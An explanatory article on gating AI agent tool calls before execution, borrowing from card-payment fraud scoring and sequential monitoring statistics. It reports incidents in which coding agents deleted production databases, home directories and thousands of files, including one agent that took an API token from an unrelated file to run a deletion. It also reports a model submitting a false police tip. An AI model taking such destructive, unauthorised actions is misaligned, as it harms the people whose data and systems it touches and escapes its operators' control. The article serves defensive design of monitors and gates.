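# Blocking single-step catastrophic agent actions with pre-execution risk scoring

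## From a proposed action to its effect: card purchases and AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools as well as producing text. Each use of a tool is an action, such as running a command on a computer, querying a database, sending a message or making a payment. Most actions do no harm, and many harmful ones leave time for someone to notice and repair the damage. A few are single-step catastrophic actions, whose harm is severe, complete before anyone can respond, and not practically reversible. For example, an agent can use one command to delete a company's production database, the live one its customers depend on, and if no usable copy exists, the data cannot be recovered.

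The remaining defence against such an action is a gate, a check that can stop an action after an agent proposes it and before it is executed. Card payments have depended on this sort of check for decades. The customer's bank decides in a fraction of a second whether to allow a purchase, partly on the basis of a risk score, a number that ranks how likely the purchase is to be fraudulent. Payments and cash transactions under the Visa brand averaged 901 million a day in fiscal 2025, according to Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Whether a check designed for purchases can protect against one disastrous agent action depends in large part on what happens between proposal and effect in each case, and on how long anyone can still undo the effect.

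### One card purchase

Suppose a customer buys a $900 laptop from an online shop. The shop, called the merchant, has a contract with an acquirer, a bank or processing firm that handles card payments for the merchant. The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card and decides whether to approve a purchase. A network such as Visa or Mastercard passes messages between the acquirer and the issuer, sets rules and works out what the banks owe one another. The network doesn't issue cards or lend money to cardholders. The purchase goes through three stages: authorization, clearing and settlement.

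In authorization, the merchant requests permission for the purchase by sending the card details and the amount to the acquirer, which passes them through the network to the issuer. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013) lists the tests as whether the card is valid, whether the account is open and in good standing, and whether it has enough money or credit for the purchase. Fraud controls operate at several points along the route. The answer then travels back to the merchant. Mastercard put its network's average response time at 130 milliseconds in 2012. Under Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025), if the issuer does not answer in time, a stand-in service or another provider of the issuer's choice decides on the request, and the issuer is liable for whatever the stand-in service approves.

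No money has moved yet. A decline ends the purchase and leaves only a record of it. An approval puts a hold on $900 of the customer's funds or credit, and the merchant can still cancel. Under Mastercard's general rules, which vary in some regions, the merchant has 24 hours from the cancellation to send a reversal message, and the issuer must release the hold within 60 minutes of matching the reversal to the original request. If the merchant never handles the physical card, the merchant or acquirer may also turn an approval into a decline within 72 hours of the request if it believes in good faith that the purchase is fraudulent. This gives a shop time to recheck a suspicious order before shipping the laptop. If the merchant or acquirer does decline the purchase, it must tell the customer that the sale cannot go ahead and supply contact details for questions.

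Clearing is the exchange of transaction details between the banks. The merchant stores its approved purchases and sends them to the acquirer in a batch, typically at least once a day. The network sorts the entries by issuer, and each issuer matches them against its authorization records, drops the holds and posts the purchases to its customers' accounts. If the merchant marked the authorization as final, the purchase must reach clearing within seven days and for the amount the issuer approved. After clearing, a merchant returns the money by sending a refund, which is a new payment in the opposite direction. Herbst-Murphy explains that when a customer enters a PIN, everywhere except Europe, a single message carries both authorization and clearing, so there is no interval between them and only the movement of money remains.

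The money moves during settlement, when the network adds up what each bank owes and is owed for the day and transfers only the net sum. Most merchants receive their money within 24 hours of submitting the batch.

Even then, the customer can seek a chargeback, which is the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it. The issuer submits the dispute to the network, which routes it to the acquirer, and the merchant may contest it. If the cardholder wins, the network subtracts the amount from the acquirer's net settlement and credits it to the issuer's. Accepted grounds include fraud, goods that never arrived, defective goods and payments that the merchant processed twice. For goods that a bankrupt merchant never delivered, Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* put the deadline in 2021 at 120 days after the last date on which the cardholder expected the goods,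 and at most 540 days after the transaction.

A chargeback moves a loss from one party to another. If a thief ordered the laptop, the cardholder may recover the $900, but the laptop is still missing. When the cardholder wins the dispute, the merchant normally bears the loss, or the acquirer does if the merchant has gone out of business. Herbst-Murphy cites an estimate by the processor TSYS that chargebacks came to half of one percent of US card volume in 2008, or about $15 billion. The card system can absorb these losses because each is a sum of money, contracts specify in advance who pays it, and the risk is spread over millions of accounts, none large enough to endanger the system.

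### One agent action

Now suppose an engineer asks an agent to clear old test data from a company's systems. The agent's language model outputs only text, and ordinary software around the model carries out the actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own".

The software sends the model the engineer's request and a list of the available tools, with the form of input each one accepts. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request to use one of the tools. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a tool call contains an identifier, the tool's name and the input for it. Here the tool might be a database client and the input a command that deletes a table called "customers_old". The software runs the command and sends the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until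 the model stops proposing tool calls. A single response can contain several tool calls, and the cycle itself doesn't require a person to look at any of them.

If the table turns out to hold live records despite its name, the deletion can only be stopped before the software runs the command. Until then the database is intact, just as the customer's money is untouched until the issuer approves a purchase. Running the command deletes the table immediately, whereas an approved card purchase does not take effect until it clears, hours or days later. No outside party has agreed in advance to cover the loss, as an acquirer has for card purchases.

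How much the engineer can undo depends on preparations made before the command ran. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, makes some of these preparations automatically. It saves the state of the code before each instruction from the user, and according to Anthropic, the user can later rewind edits that the agent made with its file-editing tools. Rewinding does not restore files that the agent changed through shell commands (typed instructions that operate a computer directly), and it usually does not restore edits by subagents (helper agents that do part of the main agent's work). The same change to a file may therefore be easy or impossible to rewind, depending on which tool the agent used. Anthropic advises users to keep relying on version control, software that stores a permanent history of a project's files, for anything beyond quick recovery.

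Some actions pass through both systems. In April 2025 Visa launched Visa Intelligent Commerce, a framework that gives agents card credentials so they can buy things for people. When an agent uses such a card, it first makes a tool call, which then leads to an ordinary authorization request that the issuer can still decline. When an agent deletes a database table, no issuer is involved, so any check has to come from the software around the model.

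### Where a gate can sit

The natural place for a gate is between the model's tool call and the software's execution of it. Claude Code lets the operator run their own program at this point, using a feature called a hook. In a worked example from Anthropic, the model proposes the shell command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Claude Code holds the call and passes it to a short script. The script finds `rm -rf` in the text and returns a denial, so Claude Code blocks the call and gives the model the reason. The check can also run outside the agent's own program, as in another Anthropic example that sends each shell command to a separate validation service before execution. A program that computes a risk score could run at the same point. It would compare the score with a threshold, the score at which the decision changes from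 allow to review, or from review to block.

At this point the gate has the full text of the action, but the action has not yet had any effect. A Claude Code hook receives the tool's name, its input, the agent's working directory and, if a subagent made the call, the subagent's identity. The command in the example identifies the directory to delete but doesn't show whether anyone still needs the contents. A card issuer receives a more uniform message, which includes the amount, the kind of card, the merchant category and the sales channel. The amount alone limits the possible loss from the purchase. A tool call has no such field, so a gate has to infer the possible loss from the command and any other information it has about the system.

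A gate works only if it is placed where it can stop an action before it runs. Some tools, including web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's own servers. Anthropic notes that the operation has usually finished by the time the developer's application receives the response. A gate inside that application would then be too late, and only the provider can put one in front of the tool.

The operator also has to decide what happens when the gate fails. When a card issuer responds too late, the network's stand-in service makes the decision. Claude Code's default is more permissive. A hook that crashes or exceeds its time limit generally does not block the call, which continues to the product's ordinary permission checks, and Anthropic warns operators not to rely on a stalled hook as a gate. Operators can change the setting so that a failure blocks the action. This stops harmless work whenever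 the gate is faulty, but without it, a crash at the wrong moment can let a catastrophic command past the gate.

### Counting a gate's errors

A gate errs when it stops a harmless action (a false positive) or lets a harmful one through (a miss). The counts below are invented round numbers that show how the usual measures relate to each other.

| Invented example | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
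| Harmful actions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| All actions | 1,080 | 99,020 | 100,100 |

The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, 100 out of 100,100, or about 0.1%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the gate blocks, 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the gate allows, 20 out of 100, or 20%. Recall is the share of harmful actions that the gate blocks, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of blocked actions that are harmful, 80 out of 1,080, or about 7%.

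So a gate with a false-positive rate of only 1% is wrong in more than nine of every ten blocks. The cause is the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is very small, the *f* term makes up most of the denominator even if *f* is small. Suppose the same gate faces 10 harmful actions instead of 100 among the same 100,000 harmless ones. It blocks 8 of the 10 and still blocks 1,000 harmless actions, so its precision falls below 1%, while its recall and false-positive rate don't change. In a test where half of the actions are harmful, the same gate would reach a precision of nearly 99%, which would badly mislead an operator whose agents almost never do anything harmful.

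These rates also give every miss the same weight. That simplification is workable for purchases, because each missed fraud has a known amount and the amounts can be added up. But of the 20 harmful agent actions that the gate in the table allowed, 19 might be nuisances and one the deletion of the production database. The miss rate would still be 20% if all 20 were nuisances. An operator who fears the deletion needs the miss rate for catastrophic actions alone, and measuring that rate requires a test with enough catastrophic actions.

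## Why monitoring over time misses harm done in one action

Operators already use monitors that typically read the record of an agent's actions, add up signs of trouble, and alert someone or stop the agent once the signs are strong enough. This suits misbehavior that takes many steps, such as copying a company's files out piece by piece, but not an action that does all of its harm at once.

### Which incidents were really one action

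A single-step catastrophic action causes severe harm, finishes before anyone can respond, and can't practically be reversed. Whether an action meets these three conditions depends partly on the setting. Losing a database is severe for a company that runs on it but trivial for someone's practice project. A response takes minutes or hours if a person has to notice the action, but may take only milliseconds if a program can cut the agent off. A deletion is reversible only if someone has a copy and can restore it.

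On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that gives a program access to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single `volumeDelete` command to Railway, which hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway required no confirmation.

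PocketOS and Railway agree that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and that the token was enough to delete a production database, but they describe the token differently. Crane says PocketOS created it to add and remove web domains and had no warning that it could also delete data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the token had account-wide access, the broadest of four available levels, and concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right level obvious.

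The harm was severe. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, and the next morning customers arrived at rental counters that had no record of their bookings. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the deletion was already complete. On April 27 Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps offsite disaster backups for all customers, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. The harm therefore came from a single action that proved reversible, but nobody at PocketOS knew it would be when the agent sent the command, and a gate would have had to decide without that information.

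In an even simpler case from December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the contents of a user's Mac with one command, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` (Claude, quoted in Willison, 2025). The first three names are folders, but `~/` stands for the user's entire home directory, so the mistake was visible in the command's text.

It is harder to tell whether the loss of 48,218 files in September 2026 was one action. A developer reported that Claude Code had deleted them from a live project in 103 seconds. The source is a Reddit post, since removed, and Antipov (2026) notes in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The developer wanted to rebuild a mirror, a separate copy of the project for testing changes. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote another to delete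 the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The new script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there.

The script logged 55,550 deletions, 7,332 of them in the old mirror. It also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores past versions of the files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes that history as unrecoverable, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. The agent warned the developer only after the script had finished.

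The agent launched the script in one action, so a monitor that watches only tool calls had no series of actions to assess while the script ran. But the script made about 540 deletions a second, and a program watching the file system could in principle have stopped it after five seconds and, if the rate was steady, saved about 95% of the files. That program would have needed to distinguish the live files from the old copy, because the job included deleting thousands of files.

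In the fourth case, the act was complete long before any response, but it was not catastrophic. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. Filling in the form may have taken several actions, but only submitting it sent the tip to the police. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Two days after that, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds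 of unintended behavior, and rated the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on a monitor has four premises:

1. A monitor that works over time raises an alarm only when the evidence from an agent's actions adds up to a set level.
2. The operator has to set that level high, because agents take so many harmless actions that a low level would cause constant false alarms.
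3. Some actions complete their harm before the evidence reaches that level.
4. Nobody can practically undo that harm afterward.

The monitor can therefore neither prevent the harm nor enable anyone to repair it, so any protection has to be in place before the action runs. That protection need not be a gate. If PocketOS's token had covered only web domains, Railway would have refused the deletion, and if deletions took effect after a delay, the fourth premise would be false. A gate matters most when an agent has, and legitimately needs, access that lets it do permanent harm.

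Anthropic drew a similar distinction in its *2025 pilot risk report* for the model Claude Opus 4. The report found that capability tests, alignment audits and monitoring data together gave strong reassurance against harm that would require the model to act reliably for a long time without being detected, but less reassurance against harm from "one-off actions".

### How many actions a monitor needs

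A monitor can accumulate evidence over an agent's actions with the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test compares the hypothesis that the agent is behaving normally with the hypothesis that it is misbehaving. For each action, the monitor computes a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the action is from a misbehaving agent than from a normal one. If the actions are independent, the ratios multiply. Adding their natural logarithms is easier, so the monitor keeps a running total of these and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

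The threshold depends on *α*, the probability of a false alarm that the operator will accept. If the agent is normal, the product of the ratios has an average value of 1, however many actions the monitor has seen. It also can't be negative. Together these facts imply that the product has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. So an operator who wants *α* = 0.001 can set the alarm at a product of 1,000, or 1/*α*, which on the logarithmic scale is ln(1/*α*). (Wald's full test also has a lower threshold, at which it stops and accepts that the agent is normal.)

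Suppose the agent is in fact misbehaving, and each action adds *D* to the total on average. The number of actions needed is then about

*n* ≈ ln(1/*α*) / *D*.

With *α* = 0.001, the threshold is about 6.9. If *D* = 0.1, a typical action is only about 1.1 times as likely from a misbehaving agent as from a normal one, and the monitor needs about 69 actions to reach the threshold. This value of *D* is illustrative, and the actual value depends on the agent and the kind of misbehavior. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for independent observations, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer on average. The operator can therefore reduce the number of actions needed only by accepting more errors or collecting more informative observations.

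Wald's test assumes that the agent is either normal or misbehaving from the start. In practice an agent may work normally for weeks and then change, for instance after reading a webpage that contains hostile instructions. By then weeks of good behavior have pushed the running total far below zero, and new evidence would first have to make up the difference. The CUSUM method, which E. S. Page published in 1954, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero. If *ℓₙ* is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for action *n*, the total is

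*Sₙ* = max(0, *Sₙ*₋₁ + *ℓₙ*),

and the monitor raises an alarm when *Sₙ* reaches a threshold.

Gary Lorden proved the matching result for delay in 1971. If *γ* is the average number of actions between false alarms when nothing is wrong, then for large *γ* no method can reduce the worst-case average delay below about ln(*γ*)/*D*. CUSUM achieves this limit. With *γ* = 1,000 and *D* = 0.1, the delay is again about 69 actions, but an operator whose agents take a million actions a day would get about 1,000 false alarms a day. Reducing that to one a day requires a *γ* of a million, which doubles the delay.

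| Average evidence per action (*D*) | Actions needed, Wald's test with *α* = 0.001 | Actions needed, change detection with *γ* = 1,000,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 691 | 1,382 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 138 |
| 1 | 7 | 14 |
| 6.9 | 1 | 2 |

Even the single action in the bottom row can be enough to cause catastrophic harm. A monitor that reads the record of completed actions detects a database deletion only after the database is gone.

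Both formulas also assume that a misbehaving agent looks different from a normal one before it does harm, but an agent about to make a mistake may look normal. In the Windows case, the developer gave the agent 11 repair jobs, and the first ten went without trouble, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). If those ten jobs looked like a normal agent's successful work, *D* was zero, and no number of further jobs like them would have raised an alarm.

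### What one action has to show

If a gate scores an action on its own, all of the evidence has to come from that action. With *n* = 1, Wald's formula requires a log-likelihood ratio of ln(1/*α*). At *α* = 0.001, the action therefore has to be about 1,000 times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones.

The gate in the previous section's invented example blocked 80% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, so it was 80 times as likely to block a harmful action as a harmless one. That is well short of 1,000. To reach 1,000 with the same recall, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.08%.

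When harmful actions are rare enough, even a likelihood ratio of 1,000 does not make a block trustworthy. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a blocked action is about as likely to be harmful as harmless. If one in a million is harmful, only about one blocked action in 1,000 is. An operator might accept those odds for an action that could destroy the company, but would not want to interrupt routine work at those odds.

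Some actions probably provide this much evidence. Hardly anyone who wants to clear out three project folders also wants to erase their home directory, so `~/` at the end of the command is close to conclusive. The PocketOS command is less clear from its text alone, because engineers do delete storage volumes and the command identified this one only by a code. It would look far more suspicious alongside the information that the volume held production data and the task concerned a test environment. The Windows script might have passed for ordinary cleanup unless the gate also had the information that 614 of the folders were links to live files. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on both the command and the information the gate has about the system.

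### A fraud-inspired detector for agents

Yu and Guo (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, apply fraud-detection methods to agents with a detector that computes a risk score before each sensitive action. The detector allows the action if the score is below a first threshold and blocks it if the score is above a second, higher one. For scores in between, the system can disable powerful tools, ask for confirmation or send the case for closer checking. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, computes the score from 42 features. These features describe the current prompt, the session so far, the proposed tool, the surrounding content and the trajectory, meaning how risk has developed from one turn to the next.

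The researchers generated 12,000 artificial interactions from templates and kept 1,200 harmless and 1,200 adversarial ones for testing. They compared detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time per check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword rules | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.4 ms |
| Language model, current turn only | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 43 ms |
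| Language model, last three turns | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 43 ms |
| Fraud-inspired detector | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 4.6 ms |

The speed is useful for any gate, but we can learn little about single-step catastrophes from the gap between 0.76 and 0.26, because all of the attacks take two to four turns. In one, the agent reads a sensitive file and then emails it to an outsider. In another, it starts with low-risk tools and works up to high-risk ones. Yu and Guo call the poor single-turn result "a property of the corpus design", because they spread the adversarial signal across turns. They also labeled every stage of an attack as adversarial, including early steps that were harmless on their own, so a detector that saw only the current turn was bound to miss many of those steps. Its alarms were almost always right, with a precision of 1.00.

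The fraud-inspired detector relies mostly on the agent's history. When Yu and Guo trained it on the trajectory features alone, it reached an F1 of 0.76, compared with zero when they used only the features of the proposed tool. The tool features record which kind of tool the agent is about to use and whether it fits the request, but they don't show, for instance, whether a command deletes a scratch folder or a production database.

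The detector's alarms are also too weak to justify blocking a single action at the standard above. If half of the test cases were adversarial, as half of the interactions were, a precision of 0.90 means that an alarm is 9 times as likely in an adversarial case as in a benign one (a likelihood ratio of 9). The detector borrows the part of fraud detection that tracks behavior over time, which can't help when there is only one harmful action.

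### Warning signs and earlier victims

One objection is that catastrophes usually follow warning signs. Before the PocketOS agent deleted anything, it searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. A monitor that detected this could have prevented the deletion.

In Wald's terms, the earlier evidence lowers the likelihood ratio that the last action needs. Suppose that taking a token from an unrelated file is 50 times as common before harmful actions as before harmless ones (an invented figure). If the two signs are independent, the deletion then needs a likelihood ratio of only 20 to bring the combined ratio to 1,000. The true figure could be much lower than 50, since programming agents have ordinary reasons to read configuration files that contain tokens. The system also still has to intervene before the deletion runs. The objection is therefore a good reason to give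 a gate access to the agent's history, but a monitor that only raises an alarm for someone to read later would not have prevented the deletion.

Harmful actions also don't always come with a warning. The Windows agent had completed ten jobs without trouble, and writing its own deletion script was at most a weak sign. In the home-directory case, the only known sign is in the destructive command itself.

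Another objection is that even if monitoring comes too late for the first victim, it can protect the next one. Payment fraud offers many chances to learn, and the PocketOS case shows that this can work for agents too. Railway had a 48-hour grace period for deletions made through its dashboard but carried out those made through its API immediately. Within days of the incident, it extended the grace period to the API. Railway's staff confirmed the change in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a support thread started by sungkhum.

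But an earlier loss had not been enough to prompt a change. Another customer had asked Railway for any restore point from before the evening of April 13, 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and pointed to the documentation. Crane's post about PocketOS, by contrast, drew more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. A loss protects others only if somebody changes the system in response, and no single provider can do this for mistakes on people's own computers. Agents kept deleting home directories after the December 2025 case. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent deleted a home directory that it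 mistook for a temporary backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes another agent that erased 700 GB during a test of safeguards against deletion.

### Harm split into small steps

Conversely, a gate that judges each action separately can miss harm spread over several actions. Suppose an agent leaks a customer database in 200 small pieces, and each transfer carries 0.1 of evidence on Wald's scale. No single transfer comes near the gate's threshold of 6.9, so the gate allows all 200. A monitor that adds up the evidence raises an alarm after about 69 transfers, when roughly a third of the data has gone. Yu and Guo's file theft needs only two steps, reading a sensitive file and sending an email. Either step may be part of the agent's job, but the combination reveals the theft.

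A gate can combine the two approaches by adding the evidence from the proposed action to the running total from past actions, and blocking the action if the sum would reach the threshold. This is the CUSUM rule, applied before the action runs instead of after. It can stop a slow leak partway through, and it can stop a first harmful action if the evidence from that action alone reaches the threshold.

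## How a payment network scores a transaction in milliseconds

Card networks already combine evidence from a pending purchase with evidence from past activity. Visa Advanced Authorization scores a purchase while the authorization request is on its way to the issuer. In 2019, Visa said its AI had analyzed all of the more than 127 billion transactions its network processed the previous year. Mastercard's equivalent is Decision Intelligence, and Mastercard (2024) announced a newer version, Decision Intelligence Pro. Both networks pass the score to the issuer.

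Stripe works on the merchant's side, processing payments for online businesses. Its product, Radar, can block a purchase before the request reaches the card network, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*. Several companies with different information may therefore score the same purchase.

### What the score means

Stripe Radar scores each payment from 0 to 99, with higher scores for riskier payments. By default, scores from 65 to 74 count as elevated risk and scores of 75 or above count as high risk, and Radar blocks high-risk payments.

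A score of 75 does not mean a 75% chance of fraud. In guidance it has since retired, Stripe advised card issuers to test its score against their own past transactions, because one issuer might find anything above 20 particularly risky. Stripe also estimated that only 10% to 30% of the transactions its issuer tools flagged were fraudulent, depending on the settings. The payment company Worldline, whose scale goes up to 100, tells merchants that about 90% of orders score below 5 and only 2% score 30 or more, so a score of 30 puts an order among the riskiest.

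If a fraud model is calibrated, about 2% of the purchases it gives a 2% chance of fraud turn out to be fraudulent. A model can rank purchases well without being calibrated. Suppose a developer trains one on every known fraud but only one in 100 good purchases, because fraud is so rare. The model's odds of fraud will be about 100 times too high, but it can still rank the purchases correctly.

If a network blocks purchases using a simple threshold, the score only needs to rank them by their probability of fraud, *p*. If the score is *s* = *g*(*p*), where *g* is any increasing function, then blocking every purchase with *s* above *g*(*t*) blocks the same purchases as blocking every purchase with *p* above *t*.

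Ranking purchases by risk score is not enough to estimate their expected losses. The expected loss is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of fraud and *L* is the amount lost if the purchase is fraudulent. A risk score ranks a €5 purchase with a 20% chance of fraud above a €5,000 purchase with a 1% chance, but their expected losses are €1 and €50. Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* describes two separate steps, in which Stripe first predicts the risk and then estimates the expected profit from each possible response.

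What a score means also depends on the event it predicts. Stripe separately predicts whether a card is stolen, whether a payment will lead to a fraudulent dispute, and whether it will trigger an early fraud warning from the card network. The Visa Account Attack Intelligence Score, which Visa (2024) introduced for online and other remote purchases, covers only enumeration attacks, in which criminals use automated scripts to test card details. A purchase by a thief who already has working card details could get a low score.

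An anomaly score instead measures how unusual a purchase is. Flinter (2026) says in *Meet Mastercard’s new generative AI model* that expensive, infrequent purchases, such as wedding rings, cause many false positives in current models. *What AI builders can learn from fraud models* (2026) reports that Mastercard is not looking for anomalies as such, because fraudsters deliberately make their purchases resemble normal customer behavior.

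### From the message to the features

Suppose an online electronics shop sends two authorization requests for the same model of €400 camera, one with Marta's card and one with Paul's. The requests look much alike. Paymentology's *Authorization samples*, a guide for companies that issue Mastercard cards, shows fields such as the date and time, the type of spending, the merchant's name and address, and the amount. According to *TransactionGPT*, a paper from Visa's research division, a transaction usually has 10 to 20 basic fields. These fields reveal little about whether the person using each card is its owner.

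The scoring system also looks up stored records of the card, the merchant and, for online purchases, the device. Visa says Advanced Authorization uses up to two years of an account's history. Stripe can use records of purchases at other businesses, and says there is a more than 92% chance that it has seen a card before.

The system uses the message and the records to compute features, the inputs to the model. One feature might be the amount divided by the cardholder's usual spending, and another might be the number of days since the card was first used on this device. The main fraud-related test in *TransactionGPT* (2025) used about 400 features on top of the basic fields.

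Marta has bought from this shop before, on the same laptop, and last year she spent €650 on a phone. Paul has had his card for just as long but has never bought from this shop or spent more than €150 at once. His request comes from a device that hasn't been used with his card before.

### Counting recent activity

Some features change from minute to minute, such as velocity counters, which record how many recent events have involved a card, device or internet address. Stripe's *Fraud scores explained* gives the example of several login and payment attempts in quick succession, which may point to automation. Another feature counts the cards previously linked to one internet address. Stripe's *How we built it* explains that a high count may come from someone trying out stolen cards but can also have a legitimate cause, so the model weighs it with other signals.

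Searching through every old purchase to get these counts would be slow, so a system can keep a running count instead. One simple design lets the old count fade over time and adds one for each new event:

*c*(new) = 1 + *c*(old) × 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *t* is the time since the last event and *h* is the time in which a count fades by half. If the count was 4 two hours ago and *h* is one hour, it has faded to 1, and a new purchase raises it to 2. The system only has to read the old count and the time of the last event, however many purchases came before.

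Marta's card has no other recent attempts. Somebody has tried Paul's card three times in the past hour, and the same device has been used to try two other people's cards today. If other banks issued those two cards, Paul's bank has no record of the attempts. According to Stripe, issuers similarly know a cardholder's spending history and account standing but can't see how the customer behaves with other payment methods or which fraud patterns involve a particular email or shipping address. Stripe therefore shares fraud signals directly with some issuers, including Capital One, Discover and American Express.

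### From features to a score

A model learns from past purchases, some of which later proved fraudulent, how much weight each feature deserves. Stripe started with relatively simple models such as logistic regression, which multiplies each feature *xᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ*, adds the results to a starting value *w*₀, and converts the total *z* into a probability:

*z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

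*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

The weights below are invented, and real systems use far more features.

| Feature | Weight | Marta | Paul |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting value | −7.0 | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| First purchase from this shop | +0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Device new to the card | +1.2 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Amount above the card's two-year maximum | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Each earlier attempt in the past hour | +0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
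| Each other card tried on the device today | +0.6 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Total (*z*) | | −7.0 | −1.3 |
| Probability of fraud (*p*) | | 0.09% | 21% |

If this model is calibrated, the same €400 purchase is more than 200 times as likely to be fraudulent on Paul's card as on Marta's. The expected loss is about €86 on Paul's card and 36 cents on Marta's. On a 0–99 scale, Paul's purchase would probably score near the top, because few purchases have a chance of fraud as high as 21%.

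Without the two other people's cards, the probability for Paul would be about 8%. The rest comes from the network's records of other accounts. Past fraud on other accounts also shaped the weights, so it affects the score even when the device has no suspicious history.

Now suppose Paul really is buying the camera, on his usual phone, with no earlier attempts. The shop is still new to him and the amount is still above his maximum, but *z* falls to −5.2 and the probability to about 0.5%. An anomaly score based only on shops and amounts would be the same in both cases.

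Even the more suspicious version of Paul's purchase has only a 21% probability of being fraudulent. If about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, as Stripe estimates, that probability corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 270, well short of the 1,000 in the earlier example of Wald's test. Nearly four in five such purchases would be genuine, which is a reason to check with Paul before declining.

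In logistic regression, a feature's weight doesn't depend on the other features unless someone adds combinations by hand. More complex models can learn combinations automatically. Stripe later paired XGBoost's decision trees, which were good at memorizing specific patterns, with a neural network that was good at generalizing from them. In mid-2022 Stripe switched to a neural network alone. Simply removing XGBoost would have reduced recall by 1.5%, so the engineers redesigned the network to make up for it. Training time fell by more than 85%, to under two hours, which let them try new ideas several times a day.

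Visa first applied a neural network to fraud scoring in 1993. Visa says its newer Deep Authorization product uses recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one event at a time and carry information from each event to the next. Decision Intelligence Pro is also a recurrent network, and The Paypers reports that it learns relationships between merchants. Roughly, it can assess how well a shop fits with the others a customer uses.

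### What the issuer adds

The network can send the score to the issuer with the authorization request, as Mastercard's *Decision Intelligence* describes. The issuer then approves the purchase, declines it or flags it for follow-up with the cardholder. Visa Risk Manager lets issuers write rules that combine the Advanced Authorization score with more than 70 transaction details. Issuers can also write rules for specific accounts and keep lists of accounts to allow or block.

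Paul's bank might require a one-time code when the score is high and the amount is above €200. A €3 coffee with the same score might go through. A rule like this accounts for the size of the possible loss, which the score leaves out. The bank can also use information the network may not have, such as a call from Paul that morning to report his card stolen.

Rules are quicker to change than models. Mastercard's *AI-powered decision management is key for the security of global payment ecosystems* says that customers can make more than 450 rule changes a week through one of its products. The underlying platform applies thousands of rules in tens of milliseconds and runs every transaction through several AI models in parallel. The issuer sets the threshold based on how many good purchases it is willing to interrupt.

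### Why it takes only milliseconds

The companies give these figures for their own products:

| Product | Information assessed | Time | Date of figure |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Visa Advanced Authorization | Over 500 attributes | About 1 ms | 2019 |
| Visa Account Attack Intelligence Score | Up to 182 attributes | 20 ms | 2024 |
| Mastercard Decision Intelligence Pro | Account, purchase, merchant and device data | Under 50 ms | 2024 |
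| Stripe Radar | Over 1,000 characteristics | Under 100 ms | About 2023 |

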